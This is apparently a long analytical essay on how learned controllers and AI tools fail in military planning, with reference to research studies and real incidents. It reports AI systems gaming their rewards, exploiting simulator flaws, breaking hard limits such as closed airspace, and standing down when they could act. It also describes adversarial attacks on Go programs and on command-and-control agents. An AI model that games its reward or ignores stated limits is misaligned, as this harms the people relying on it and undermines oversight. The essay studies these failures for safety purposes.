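Corbett ran a baseline and then changed one setting at a time. Every run finished within four hours on a single desktop computer, less than the six hours Corbett allows for planning at this level. The rewards below are averages over the second half of training.

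| Condition | What changed | Average reward | Enemy killed per episode | Friendly losses per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | 7.75 | 0 | 0 |
| No curiosity | No bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations | 8.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower learning rate | Smaller adjustments to the policy | 1.77 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Shorter horizon | Learning from stretches of 256 steps | 8.66 | 0 | 0 |
| No squad rewards | No points for individual kills and losses | 2.04 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

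In four of the five conditions, the reward levelled off and the squad killed nobody. The squad earns points only for killing and for getting closer to the enemy, so the 8.66 points in the best-scoring of these four conditions must have come from getting closer. At 0.002 points each time, that takes at least 4,330 of the 5,000 decisions, if each step counts as one decision. The squad would therefore have moved toward the enemy for nearly the whole episode without ever fighting.

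The small reward can add up to more than the reward for success. Over five thousand decisions, 0.002 per decision comes to +10, while destroying the enemy squad earns +5. A victory without losses would also earn about 4.5 points for ten individual kills, for a total of roughly 9.5 plus whatever the squad earned on the way in. A long approach therefore earns about as much as a victory without losses, with no risk of the −5 penalty. Even walking back and forth earns about 3 points over an episode, because a step forward and a step back together earn 0.0012.

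But this doesn't prove that the reward table caused the failure. Training used a discount of 0.99, which shrinks later rewards, so an endless approach is worth only 0.002/(1 − 0.99), or 0.2. A +5 reward that lies k decisions ahead is worth 5 × 0.99ᵏ, which exceeds 0.2 for any k up to about 320. Training should therefore have favored winning once the policy had learned to win from close range. Corbett's explanation is that training settled on a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve although a very different one would do better. The two explanations are compatible, because the approach reward created a local optimum and the penalties for a failed attack discouraged the experiments that might have led to a successful one. A run with a much smaller approach reward would help to separate them.

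The last row's total isn't comparable with the others because it leaves out the points for individual kills and losses. Adding those points at the table's values (0.45 for one kill, less 0.25 for half a loss) brings the total to about 2.2, still far below the totals for the three conditions in which nobody fired an effective shot. A buyer who chose by reward would therefore reject the only version that had learned to fight. Corbett caught the problem by counting kills and losses separately.

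A larger experiment shows the same gap between reward and mission in an air-strike planner. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (Bagci, Yalcindag et al., 2026) trained several planners in a commercial wargame simulator, on five scenarios with 8,000 practice missions each. A planner chose the routes, weapons, timing of attacks on air defences and condition for continuing, and could also recommend standing down. Three absolute limits required crewed aircraft to return, to keep fuel in reserve and to stay out of closed airspace.

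The planner trained on reward alone earned the highest reward and broke a limit in 44 percent of its 3,000 test missions. Three-quarters of these violations were flights through closed airspace, and the rest were losses of crewed aircraft. The reward contained no term for closed airspace, and routes through it earned slightly more reward than the open routes the planner had found, so the planner recommended the forbidden routes in every mission of some scenarios.

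Adding the limits to training helped, but it mattered whether they applied on average or in each scenario. Some planners had to keep violations below 5 percent on average across scenarios. One averaged 3.4 percent, but its rate was 17 percent in one scenario and zero in the other four. A planner that had to meet the limit in each scenario committed violations in only 0.5 percent of missions, but its reward was about a sixth lower than the unconstrained planner's, and it stood down about a quarter of the time.

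A learned controller can also fail by standing down. In two scenarios, most of the constrained training runs ended with a reward no better than staying at home, although the unconstrained planner had sometimes found a plan that hit the target and broke no limit. A planner with a clean safety record may therefore never have learned the mission. Bagci and colleagues point out that the violation record alone can't show whether a planner failed to find an acceptable plan or none existed.

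Designers disagree about how detailed a reward should be. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) compared detailed rewards with very simple ones for programs that defend computer networks. The detailed rewards subtracted points for each compromised machine and each defensive action that had drawbacks, while the best simple ones gave a point whenever no machine was compromised. They trained each version 25 times and judged it by the number of compromised machines, counted separately from the reward. The simple rewards produced better defenders with less severe worst cases, and these defenders used the actions with drawbacks sparingly even though the rewards didn't penalize them.

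This only works if the program encounters the rewarded event often. In the simpler of the two simulators, a reward that changed only when the whole network was lost gave the worst average results. AGAMOTTO's +5 reward has the same weakness, since the squad hardly ever earned it. For a command system, the outcome of an operation is the reward that best matches the goal, but it is also the one a controller would encounter least often in training.

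Scholl and colleagues warn that specialists unfamiliar with mission planning may not recognise undesirable behaviour and so may be unable to write a reward that discourages it. Goecks and colleagues found that trained policies sacrificed units when this raised the final score. The researchers added a penalty for losses but had trouble balancing it against the other goals.

Ordinary testing often misses these failures because it scores the controller on the training reward, or something close to it, so a good score shows only that the controller learned what training rewarded.

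### The simulator is not the war

A policy that performs very well in its simulator can still fail outside it. The simplest cause is missing or faulty physics. In early experiments by Goecks and colleagues, the controller learned to exploit a simulator flaw that let armoured vehicles cross impassable terrain. They note that people often miss such exploits during training and find them only when they examine the trained policy's behaviour. Their remedy is to use the controller to find the simulator's flaws, which is sensible as long as somebody checks how the vehicles behave as well as the score.

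Features missing from a simulator are harder to spot than features it gets wrong, because nothing absurd appears on the screen. AGAMOTTO's simulated soldiers can't take cover inside buildings, call for artillery or send two people ahead to scout a road. The best plan in the simulation may be a poor one for a real squad that can do all three.

Careful measurement reduces the differences between a simulator and reality but doesn't eliminate them. *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes policies for a drone that chases another drone. The simulator's flight model came from real flight data, but the policies were still sensitive to errors in mass, inertia and motor limits. Engineers can measure those quantities on a bench, but a simulator of military decisions may also have to model things nobody can measure that way, such as an enemy commander's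 willingness to counter-attack.

Learned controllers can fail because of distribution shift, a difference between the situations they met in training and those they meet in use. A change of equipment can cause it. In *BVR Sim*, Sun and Tan (2026) trained an air-combat policy on a simulated F-16 and then gave it four other aircraft without retraining it. It won 45.5 percent of its fights on average, even with a flight controller adapted to each aircraft. The size of any drop in performance depends on the policy's win rate in the F-16, but a force would have to measure it each time it upgraded its aircraft. A change of place has a similar effect on image recognisers. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a policy group, gives the example of a model trained on overhead pictures of Houston, which would do badly over Russia or Germany because the landscape looks different.

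The enemy can also behave in ways the simulator never generated. The clearest tests of this come from research on automated defence of computer networks, where the attacker is a program that experimenters can change. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) describes a defender that identifies its opponent and applies a matching specialist policy. Against a slower attacker, it chose the specialist for a fast, direct attacker and did very badly. A slower attacker should be easier to stop, so the policy's response evidently depended on the pace of the attack.

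Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, examined the two main reference defenders on a widely used network-defence benchmark. They replaced the usual attacker, which spends much of its time exploring, with one that seized control of machines faster and concentrated on doing damage. Both defenders' losses grew about sixfold. Some of that increase would have occurred with any defender, because the new attacker does more harm. The comparison still shows that a defender's score against one scripted attacker is a poor guide to how it will perform against another.

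The same audit found that the simulator distorted the score. When a program sends an order to an agent that is still busy with an earlier one, the simulator discards the order without an error message. If the order was to restore a machine, the simulator still deducts a point. The benchmark's published reward tables don't list a penalty for restoring machines, but that penalty accounted for 41 percent of one defender's total loss in the standard setting. A buyer comparing two products on this benchmark could choose the one that better fits an undocumented scoring rule.

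Holding back some scenarios for the final test doesn't solve the problem if the same simulator generates them, because they share its physics, its model of the enemy and its omissions. If the simulator never produces a flood, even a thousand new test crossings of the river won't show how the controller handles a flood.

More varied training helps. In the network-defence experiments, a program trained against two attackers did slightly better than one trained against a single attacker, even when facing that single attacker. But varied training covers only the variations someone thought to include, and Goecks and colleagues say that how much variety is enough is an open question.

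### An opponent who looks for the weakness

An enemy, unlike the weather, may search for gaps in a controller's training. The best-known demonstration comes from Go. KataGo is a freely available Go program that plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes programs trained only to beat KataGo, using less than 14 percent of the computing power that went into training it. They won more than 97 percent of games against a version of KataGo with enough search to be superhuman. Amateurs could beat these programs, but the programs beat KataGo by steering games toward a kind of position that it misjudged. Human experts learned to beat KataGo the same way.

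KataGo's average strength had not revealed this weakness. Go is also an unusually favourable case for the defender, because the rules are fixed, the whole board is visible and the program had always trained against an opponent trying to win.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* and trained new attackers against each improved program.

| Defence | Against the attacks it had trained on | Against newly trained attackers |
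|---|---|---|
| Practice on positions from the known attack | Never lost to the original attacker | Lost 91% of games in one test; a later version lost 56% even with very deep search |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Won over 95% of games at moderate search | Lost 81% at moderate search, 42% at very deep search |
| A different type of neural network | – | Still lost to the same family of attacks |

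The second defence is closest to what a careful army would do, but one new attacker defeated it with under 5 percent of the defender's computing power. Most of the new attacks were so similar to the old one that a human who could stop one could stop the others. The program had learned to handle the examples but not to generalise from them. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play caused this, since a program that practises only against an equally strong opponent rarely meets an unusual one.

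Later work has improved matters, but it is hard to judge by how much. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) designed a network that takes in more of the board at once. It cut an attacker's estimated chance of success from 70 to 24 percent, measured on 24 games supplied by the researchers behind the original attack. Two of the defences that Tseng and colleagues defeated had also performed well against old attacks, so the important question is still how well the new network would resist a new attacker. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports the same pattern in StarCraft II, where a defence trained against an attack collapsed once the attackers retrained.

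Some researchers want performance guarantees instead of repairs. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) reviews methods that train a policy on tampered inputs and seeks a lower bound on the policy's performance. Such a guarantee covers only the kind and amount of tampering its designers assumed. It wouldn't cover an enemy who parks decoy bridging equipment by the southern ford, because that doesn't tamper with the inputs.

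Tampering with inputs is nevertheless a real threat to command systems. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues, 2023) tested controllers on Tiger Claw, the same wadi-crossing scenario on which the Army's artificial commander was trained. An attacker slightly altered the battlefield picture before it reached the controller. In most cases, even very small changes sharply reduced the controller's reward over 100 simulated battles. Blue's aircraft, which were critical to winning, finished with an average of 2 percent of their health, compared with 77 percent for Red's. Blue units wavered in place or moved to parts of the map where there was no enemy. In a second scenario, where Blue had to defend Fort Irwin, its forces retreated and avoided fighting. Blue's losses rose only slightly, so casualty figures alone would not have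 revealed the failure.

The attacker in these tests had complete access to the policy and could change its inputs at will, which in practice would require a serious security breach. Poorly trained controllers resisted the tampering better than well-trained ones. Dabholkar and colleagues hypothesize that this was because the poorly trained controllers' choices depended less on the details of what they observed. If the hypothesis holds generally, training a controller to perform better on average can also make it easier to mislead.

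Some learned programs have held up well against expert human opponents. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) describes Ataraxos, a program for Stratego, a board game in which each side hides the identity of its pieces. Ataraxos played 20 games against a human champion with 15 Dutch national titles, who knew that it would not adapt and was free to probe for weaknesses. It scored 85 percent, counting each draw as half a win. It then won 38 of 40 games against visitors to the world championship. These results are good evidence that Ataraxos is strong against people, in a game whose hidden information makes it more like war than Go is. But a person playing 20 games has far less opportunity to find weaknesses than a program trained to attack Ataraxos would have. KataGo also beat people easily before someone trained a program against it.

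Test matches between rival products can therefore mislead a buyer. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) compared programs for a card game and found that agents closely matched against each other were 28 points apart when each faced an opponent trained to beat it. The comparison used only one training run per program. In *Alpha-Kitten* (2026), which concerns another card game, the training method that ranked first against every outside opponent finished near the bottom of the developers' own playoff. A likely reason is that programs trained mainly against copies of themselves become good at beating opponents that play as they do, and the playoff included many such opponents.

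### Invented facts, ignored limits and changing answers

Some failures are specific to language models. A model trained on text produces a likely continuation of its prompt, and a likely answer is not always true. Stadelmann's *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* describes a "reasoning" model, which works through a problem before answering, that was given a question about a surgeon and a boy. The question said the surgeon was the boy's father and asked who the surgeon was to the boy. The model answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother. That is the answer to a well-known riddle, which never describes the surgeon as the boy's father. The many copies of the riddle in the training text outweighed the plain wording of the question.

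Newer models may well get this one right, but the same mistake could still occur whenever a situation resembles a famous one and differs in an important detail. For example, a staff officer might describe a textbook river crossing, except that the near bank is mined. The planner could return the textbook plan, well written and otherwise complete, with confident instructions for approaching the near bank that ignore the mines. An evaluator who graded the plan only for fluency and doctrine would pass it.

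Inconsistency is easier to measure than inaccuracy, because the tester needs to know only that two questions are equivalent, not what the right answer is. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) asked language models to evaluate chess positions and altered but equivalent versions of them. Every model often gave equivalent positions ratings that differed by more than three pawns, which is usually the difference between a balanced game and a won one. For most of the alterations, more accurate models were also more consistent, except that the top two models swapped places, so this weakness should shrink as models improve.

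A model can consistently give the wrong answer to a problem, or answer correctly in some versions of it but not others. *TsuGO* (2026) describes a test for this in which a language model solves Go problems, then solves them again after the board has been rotated or reflected, or the colours swapped. A military version of this perturbation test would rotate the map or rename the units, then check whether the model still recommends the same crossing site.

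Testing a planner only once on each question can hide inconsistent answers. Suppose a planner recommends the sound northern site on 80 percent of runs and the flooded ford on the rest. It has an 80 percent chance of passing a single test run. Five runs would have a 67 percent chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of exposing the bad answer. On the night of the operation, the staff may run the planner only once, with a 20 percent chance that it recommends the ford.

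Some older criticisms of language models now apply less. The DASH-3 organisers saw no invented output, although the winning tool had worked from a tidied briefing, so invention seems to be less of a problem when the prompt contains the facts in good order. But Rabanser and colleagues found that inconsistency persisted while accuracy rose.

Ignoring stated limits is the least understood of these failures. The experiment with paired software agents gives a rough idea of how often it happens. If the agents' failures had been independent, both would have failed on 14.6 percent of missions. If the two agents were equally reliable, each must therefore have broken a hard rule on about 38 percent (0.38 × 0.38 is about 0.146). The agents weren't planning a battle, so this rate can't be applied to a military headquarters, but nobody seems to have a better figure for military planning. Bagci and colleagues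 knew of no learning-based planner, including COA-GPT, that gives a tested probability of breaking a stated limit along with its plan.

### Confident when wrong

Every one of these errors would do less harm if the controller flagged its own doubtful answers. Many controllers do attach a confidence figure to their outputs, and the figure is useful if it is calibrated, which means that outputs with a stated confidence of q are right in a share q of cases:

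P(output is right | stated confidence = q) = q

Of the recommendations marked 90 percent, nine in ten should prove sound.

Stadelmann explains that calibration breaks down in unfamiliar situations because training fits a curve through known examples. The curve stays close to the truth where those examples are dense, but it can take almost any value where they are sparse. The model still returns a value there, with nothing to mark it as a guess. If a river gauge reads higher than it ever did in training, for example, the model will still rank the crossing sites.

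*Adversarial policies in Go* reports that when an attacker surrounds and captures a large group of KataGo's stones, the program "remains confident of victory, even many moves after it has irreversibly lost". KataGo learned to estimate who is winning in the same training that taught it to choose moves, so the blind spot that lost the game also hid the loss. A commander who relied on such a controller to report that a crossing was going badly would find out late. ARI expects targeting software moved from one theatre to another to fail in the same way, producing confident outputs that neither the operator nor the system can reliably recognise as wrong at the time.

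Engineers can improve confidence estimates by training several models and treating disagreement as a warning, or by adjusting the stated confidence to match results on test data. Stadelmann notes that these methods need extra computing power and expertise and are often absent from commercial systems. They can work well in familiar conditions. The safest air-strike planner in the tests by Bagci and colleagues chose only among plans that a calibrated risk model had approved, and its observed violation rate stayed below 5 percent in every scenario. The test missions varied the positions of the defences and targets, but the researchers had calibrated the model in the same five scenarios, which made the test easier than one in a new scenario.

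Good calibration can also hide bad decisions, because it too is an average. Suppose the controller that produces 1,000 outputs during the river crossing, five of them decisive, assigns 95 percent confidence to every output. If 950 are right, its calibration is perfect, yet the 50 wrong outputs could include all five decisive ones. A chart of confidence against accuracy would not reveal this. A tester would have to check calibration on decisive situations separately, and there are rarely enough of them to do so.

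### Which failures fall on the decisive choices?

A mistake that is spread evenly over a controller's outputs mostly lands on fuel loads and march tables. The dangerous ones collect where the situation is unusual and the stakes are high. Distribution shift does this almost by definition, and a simple mixture shows how strongly. Let u be the share of situations that differ materially from training. Then

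p = (1 − u) × p(familiar) + u × p(unfamiliar)

Suppose a hypothetical controller errs 1 percent of the time in familiar situations and 40 percent of the time in unfamiliar ones. If 2 percent of routine situations are unfamiliar, its routine error rate is 1.8 percent, and few people would notice the difference. If 30 percent of decisive situations are unfamiliar, its error rate in them is 12.7 percent, and the chance of at least one error in five such decisions is 49 percent if errors are independent. Testing only in familiar situations would give an estimate of 5 percent.

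Flaws are more dangerous when an enemy searches for them, because the enemy can also choose when to exploit them. A flaw that appears in one situation in a thousand has about a 0.5 percent chance of affecting at least one of five randomly chosen decisions. An opponent who knows of the flaw and can bring that situation about will save it for a critical operation, since using it earlier on something trivial would warn the other side to repair it. The attackers that beat the Go program KataGo made a rare kind of position arise in nearly every game. Deliberate exploitation is therefore potentially the most damaging of these failures, although it requires an enemy with access to the controller, a copy of it or long experience of its behaviour.

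Errors in the reward are more evenly spread between routine and decisive choices. The strike planner's routes crossed closed airspace in mission after mission, and anyone who looked at them would have seen it. Discounting does skew these errors toward decisive choices, because it gives distant results little weight and the consequences of a decisive choice may be a long way off. At a discount of 0.99 per decision, a result 500 decisions ahead keeps less than 1 percent of its weight, so training gives the controller little incentive to hold back the reserve for the following morning.

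Language models are probably inconsistent on routine and decisive questions alike, and a staff with time to spare can expose this by asking the same question again. Asking again helps much less when every copy of the controller shares a flaw, because the answers may all agree and be wrong.

Overconfidence causes harm in combination with the other failures. It does not change p, but it lowers d, the chance that review corrects the mistake in time. An officer with an hour to check twenty recommendations will start with the ones marked doubtful. The officer will check the flooded ford last, because it was marked 95 percent when no training example indicated a lower figure.

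## What stops a wrong output before it is acted on

Review is the last chance to stop a controller's wrong output from doing harm. In the formula for mission failure, d is the chance that review corrects a wrong output in time. Human reviewers also fail at some rate, which depends on their time, information and training, so d is less than 1 even when a person does the review.

Review can break down in three places. The reviewer may never examine the output, may examine it and miss the error, or may spot the error too late to change the order. So d is a product:

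d = P(examined) × P(recognised, if examined) × P(corrected in time, if recognised)

Suppose a staff officer at the river crossing examines 90 percent of the controller's recommendations, recognises 70 percent of the errors in those, and gets 80 percent of the corrections to the commander in time. Each rate is fairly high, but their product, d, is only about 0.5.

Adding reviewers can help. Three reviewers who each catch half of all errors would together catch 87.5 percent if their misses were independent. But if two of them sign because they have seen the first signature, the three would still catch only 50 percent.

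### The false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, several people in the US military handled a false intelligence report before anyone stopped it. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, relying on four anonymous sources.

During the war with Iran, an analyst at a special operations command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the cargo manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and produced the false conclusion that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, according to Schuler's (2026) summary, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*. The analyst did not notice the error and used AI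 again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

Commanders began preparing to intercept the ship. In the passages of CNN's story quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), two sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said that military planes were in the air. Just before the planned operation, officials looked more closely at the report and found that the analyst had used a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. The military called off the boarding.

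| Step | What could have stopped the error | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot answers the query | An answer that showed its evidence and its doubts | Unknown, because nobody has published the exchange |
| The analyst reads the answer | A comparison with the manifest and the intercepts | Failed |
| AI formats the report | A clear label saying that a chatbot had reached the conclusion | Apparently missing, since officials discovered this later |
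| The report circulates | A second analyst who checks the sources | Failed, or there was no such check |
| Commanders plan the boarding | A demand for corroboration before any aircraft take off | Failed |
| Officials make a late check | A close look at the underlying intelligence | Held |

The second use of AI, to reformat the report, probably did much of the damage, even if it didn't change the substance of the finding. Schuler notes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Busy readers take the right headings and wording as a sign of care, because a report that had them used to take somebody hours to write. A chatbot can now produce them in seconds. Reformatting therefore makes later readers less likely to recognise an error, and perhaps less likely to examine the report at all.

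The late check worked, so the error directly wasted only some flying and preparation. But one success is poor evidence of how often such checks succeed. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that CNN's sources said comparable errors had happened before and that the services have no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in target selection. The published accounts do not give the number of earlier errors or how many of them got past review. Boarding a Chinese ship is also unusual and dangerous enough that the plan may have attracted scrutiny that a routine target would not.

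CNN did not specify what the ship was carrying or where it was going (The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, 2026). The public account also does not explain exactly how the analyst used AI or how the error came to light (Keating, *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, 2026). How the error came to light matters most for estimating d, because other commanders can count on the same protection if officials caught the error in a check they make before every boarding, but not if one officer happened to be suspicious.

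The chatbot may be only part of the problem. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a wargaming programme at Stanford University, told Keating that there have always been bad intelligence officers who didn't question where their data came from. In 1993, long before chatbots, the United States accused the Chinese ship *Yinhe* of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran, and an inspection in Saudi Arabia found none. Schneider argues that AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while knowing less about where the data came from. It also lets one analyst produce a polished false report without involving colleagues who might have objected.

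### The school at Minab

In the other well-known case from the same war, no check caught the error. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, an American strike hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, attributed the strike to a US "targeting error" and put the death toll at 175 or more. Keating reports that more than 150 people died, most of them children.

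The record is clearest about the outdated data. According to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the United States had classified the building as an Iranian naval facility before it became a school. An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, and the warning never reached commanders. Analysts reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database, and the imagery in use was seven years old.

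These reviews show that repetition can add little when every reviewer consults the same database and the same old pictures, because the tenth reviewer will identify a naval facility just as the first did. The 2019 analyst had evidence the other reviewers lacked, but no way of getting it to them. In terms of the three parts of d, this analyst examined the site and apparently recognised that something had changed, but the correction never arrived.

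American doctrine also includes an optional procedure called target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, reviewed its targets before the campaign, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone started the vetting process. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it for the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable.

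AI's role is disputed. The military was using Palantir's Maven Smart System with Anthropic's Claude model embedded in it, and the combined system suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder. This does not establish that the software proposed the school as a target. It may have only ranked or displayed a target that planners had listed years before.

*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), an article in a partisan newsletter, relays a Bloomberg report on an unreleased Pentagon review. Officials involved in the review reportedly said that overreliance on AI contributed to the strike, along with flawed intelligence, old imagery and staffing cuts. The article's headline goes further than this because it mentions only AI. Outsiders can't judge how much AI contributed until the Pentagon publishes the evidence.

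One view is that AI made little difference. The database was wrong before Maven existed, and a planner with a paper map and the same database would have selected the same building. Targeting data for Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old. On this view, Minab is like the river-crossing case in which the recommendation was sound given the available evidence, but the evidence was faulty.

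The opposing view is that AI mattered because it made so many targets possible. If each target has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal error that nobody catches, a strike on 1,000 targets has a 63 percent chance of including at least one (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). But a slower campaign against the same list would eventually reach the same school. Speed makes the error more likely only if it takes away time people would have spent checking, and planners can check fixed buildings months before a war. The dispute is therefore about whether people checked less because they had the software.

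The answer may be in the independent inquiry that the Pentagon opened in March into the Iran school strike. The Pentagon interviewed service members involved in the strike but had not released the results when The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed CNN's reporting on the delay. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded the findings on 13 July.

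Palantir has since changed Maven to re-review the underlying intelligence before making a recommendation, according to a Bloomberg report that Keating cites. How much this helps depends on which sources Maven reviews. If it rereads the same database, it will find the same naval facility. A check against the disconnected intelligence tool could have found the 2019 note. Some targeting experts suggest an automated comparison with public services such as Google Maps, which would flag anomalies for a person to examine. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

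Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that there is no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. He also called targeting a moribund career field that had declined over two decades of counterterrorism, and recalled that in 2017 he could barely find people for these jobs. Better software can't raise d very far if few officers can recognise a bad target.

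### Patriot batteries in 2003

Soldiers trusted automated systems too much long before language models existed. The American Patriot air-defence system tracks objects by radar, classifies them with hand-written rules, and either recommends an engagement or, in automatic mode, fires by itself. It is not a learned controller, but its crews had the same task as officers who review a learned controller's output.

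On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait detected a British Tornado returning from a mission. The software classified the aircraft as an incoming anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew tried to identify it electronically but got no valid reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both of the Tornado's crew.

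The British Ministry of Defence's 2004 inquiry identified a combination of causes, any one of which might have been harmless in other circumstances. The classification criteria were broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles found anywhere in the world, not just those Iraq might have. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not easily consult the wider air picture. Their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats, with little on identifying false alarms. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed as well.

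On 2 April, the Patriot system mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the officer in charge ordered the launchers to be made ready but did not order them to fire. They fired because the system was in automatic mode. The officer was already suspicious of the system after the Tornado was shot down, but did not realise that making the launchers ready would amount to approving a launch.

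In a January 2005 summary report on Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The board also explained why such rare errors were to be expected. With about 41,000 aircraft sorties and some 60 Patriot units in the theatre, Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Even a tiny chance of misclassification each time would eventually produce a false target, and a human would then have about a minute to recognise it as false.

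John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, puts most of the blame on decisions made years before the war. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley argues that the Army developed the automation without enough thought for the people who would supervise it. Tests had shown that the system misclassified tracks, but the Army didn't resolve the problem. It then trained crews with routine drills that taught them to follow the system and gave them little practice in judging it. Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automatic, even if humans are officially in control. Those decisions had brought d in the formula close to zero before the Tornado took off.

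Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita reach a similar conclusion in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), which compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis, a shipboard air-defence system. They trace overreliance on automation to the user, the technical design and the organisation, so warning operators to be careful addresses only part of the problem.

The case for automation is also strong. Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and the Defense Science Board could confirm eight of the engagements as successes. A crew that waited for certainty each time would probably have done worse. More human control isn't always safer. In July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's Aegis system had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, but crew members under great stress reported that it was descending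 toward them.

### Plans that are almost right

Staff reviewing a machine-made plan have much more to read than Patriot's crews, who had to judge a symbol on a screen, and the plan's errors may be hard to find. The Air Force found this in DASH-2, an experiment held in Las Vegas in the summer of 2025. It preceded the experiment in which the best tool scored 97 percent. Six companies and one in-house team built tools to match aircraft and weapons to targets. The tools generated 10 courses of action in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to generate three, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Major General Robert Claude, who helped lead the project, said that the machine-made plans "weren't necessarily completely viable".

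Claude described the mistakes as subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave the example of a plan that assigns a weapon with an infrared sensor to a target under cloud, which can block the heat the sensor detects. Claude said the developers had only two weeks to build their tools, too little time to include all the checks. Claude expected later versions to account for such factors.

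The weapon in this example might suit the target, and the weather report might be accurate. The error appears only when somebody considers the two together. A plan that rests on 20 facts contains 190 pairs of facts, and even more groups of three. An officer who reads the plan from top to bottom can check and approve all 20 facts without comparing the weapon with the weather. Experienced officers do better because they know which combinations tend to cause trouble. But they need to be experts on the particular weapon, and a plan that spans air, sea and cyber operations may need several such experts.

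Developers will probably remove the obvious errors first because they are the easiest to find, and a buyer could easily miss how this affects d. Suppose a tool makes obvious errors in 2 percent of its plans and subtle errors in another 2 percent, and review catches 95 percent of the obvious errors but only 30 percent of the subtle ones.

| | Early version | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 2% | 0% |
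| Subtle errors | 2% | 2% |
| Total error rate, p | 4% | 2% |
| Share of errors that review catches, d | 62.5% | 30% |
| Wrong plans that reach the commander | 1.5% | 1.4% |

The tool's error rate has halved, but the commander receives almost as many wrong plans as before, because the developers removed the errors that reviewers were already catching. If a headquarters measured d on the early version and assumed it would stay the same, it would expect 0.75 percent of plans to be wrong after review, about half the true figure. These numbers are invented, and a developer who worked on the subtle errors would get a much better result. But d can change with each update, so an army has to measure it again whenever it updates the tool.

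### Reviewing against the clock

DASH-2 also shows how review can use up the time that automation saves. The human staff took 16 minutes to write three plans, more than five minutes each, and learned about the problem as they worked. If officers spent the same 16 minutes reviewing ten machine-made plans, they would have 96 seconds for each and would lack that understanding of the problem. Reviewing each plan for two minutes would take 20 minutes, longer than the staff took to write its three. The tool still offers more options, and a staff could review only the best two or three. But the 400-fold speedup that Breaking Defense calculated covers only the generation of plans, not planning as a whole.

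The number of errors also grows with the number of plans. Suppose one plan in five is flawed, whether people or software wrote it. On average, 0.6 of the staff's three plans would be flawed, compared with two of the software's ten.

Reporting from Gaza describes review under much greater pressure. Keating recounts a report in the magazine *+972* that Israeli personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system that identified suspected members of Hamas, despite evidence that it was wrong in as many as 10 percent of cases. Some of the magazine's sources said they spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. The Israeli military disputes this account and describes Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-check intelligence. If the sources are right, the check could catch a mistake about a target's sex but hardly one about whether he belonged to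 Hamas, which was the judgement the system had made.

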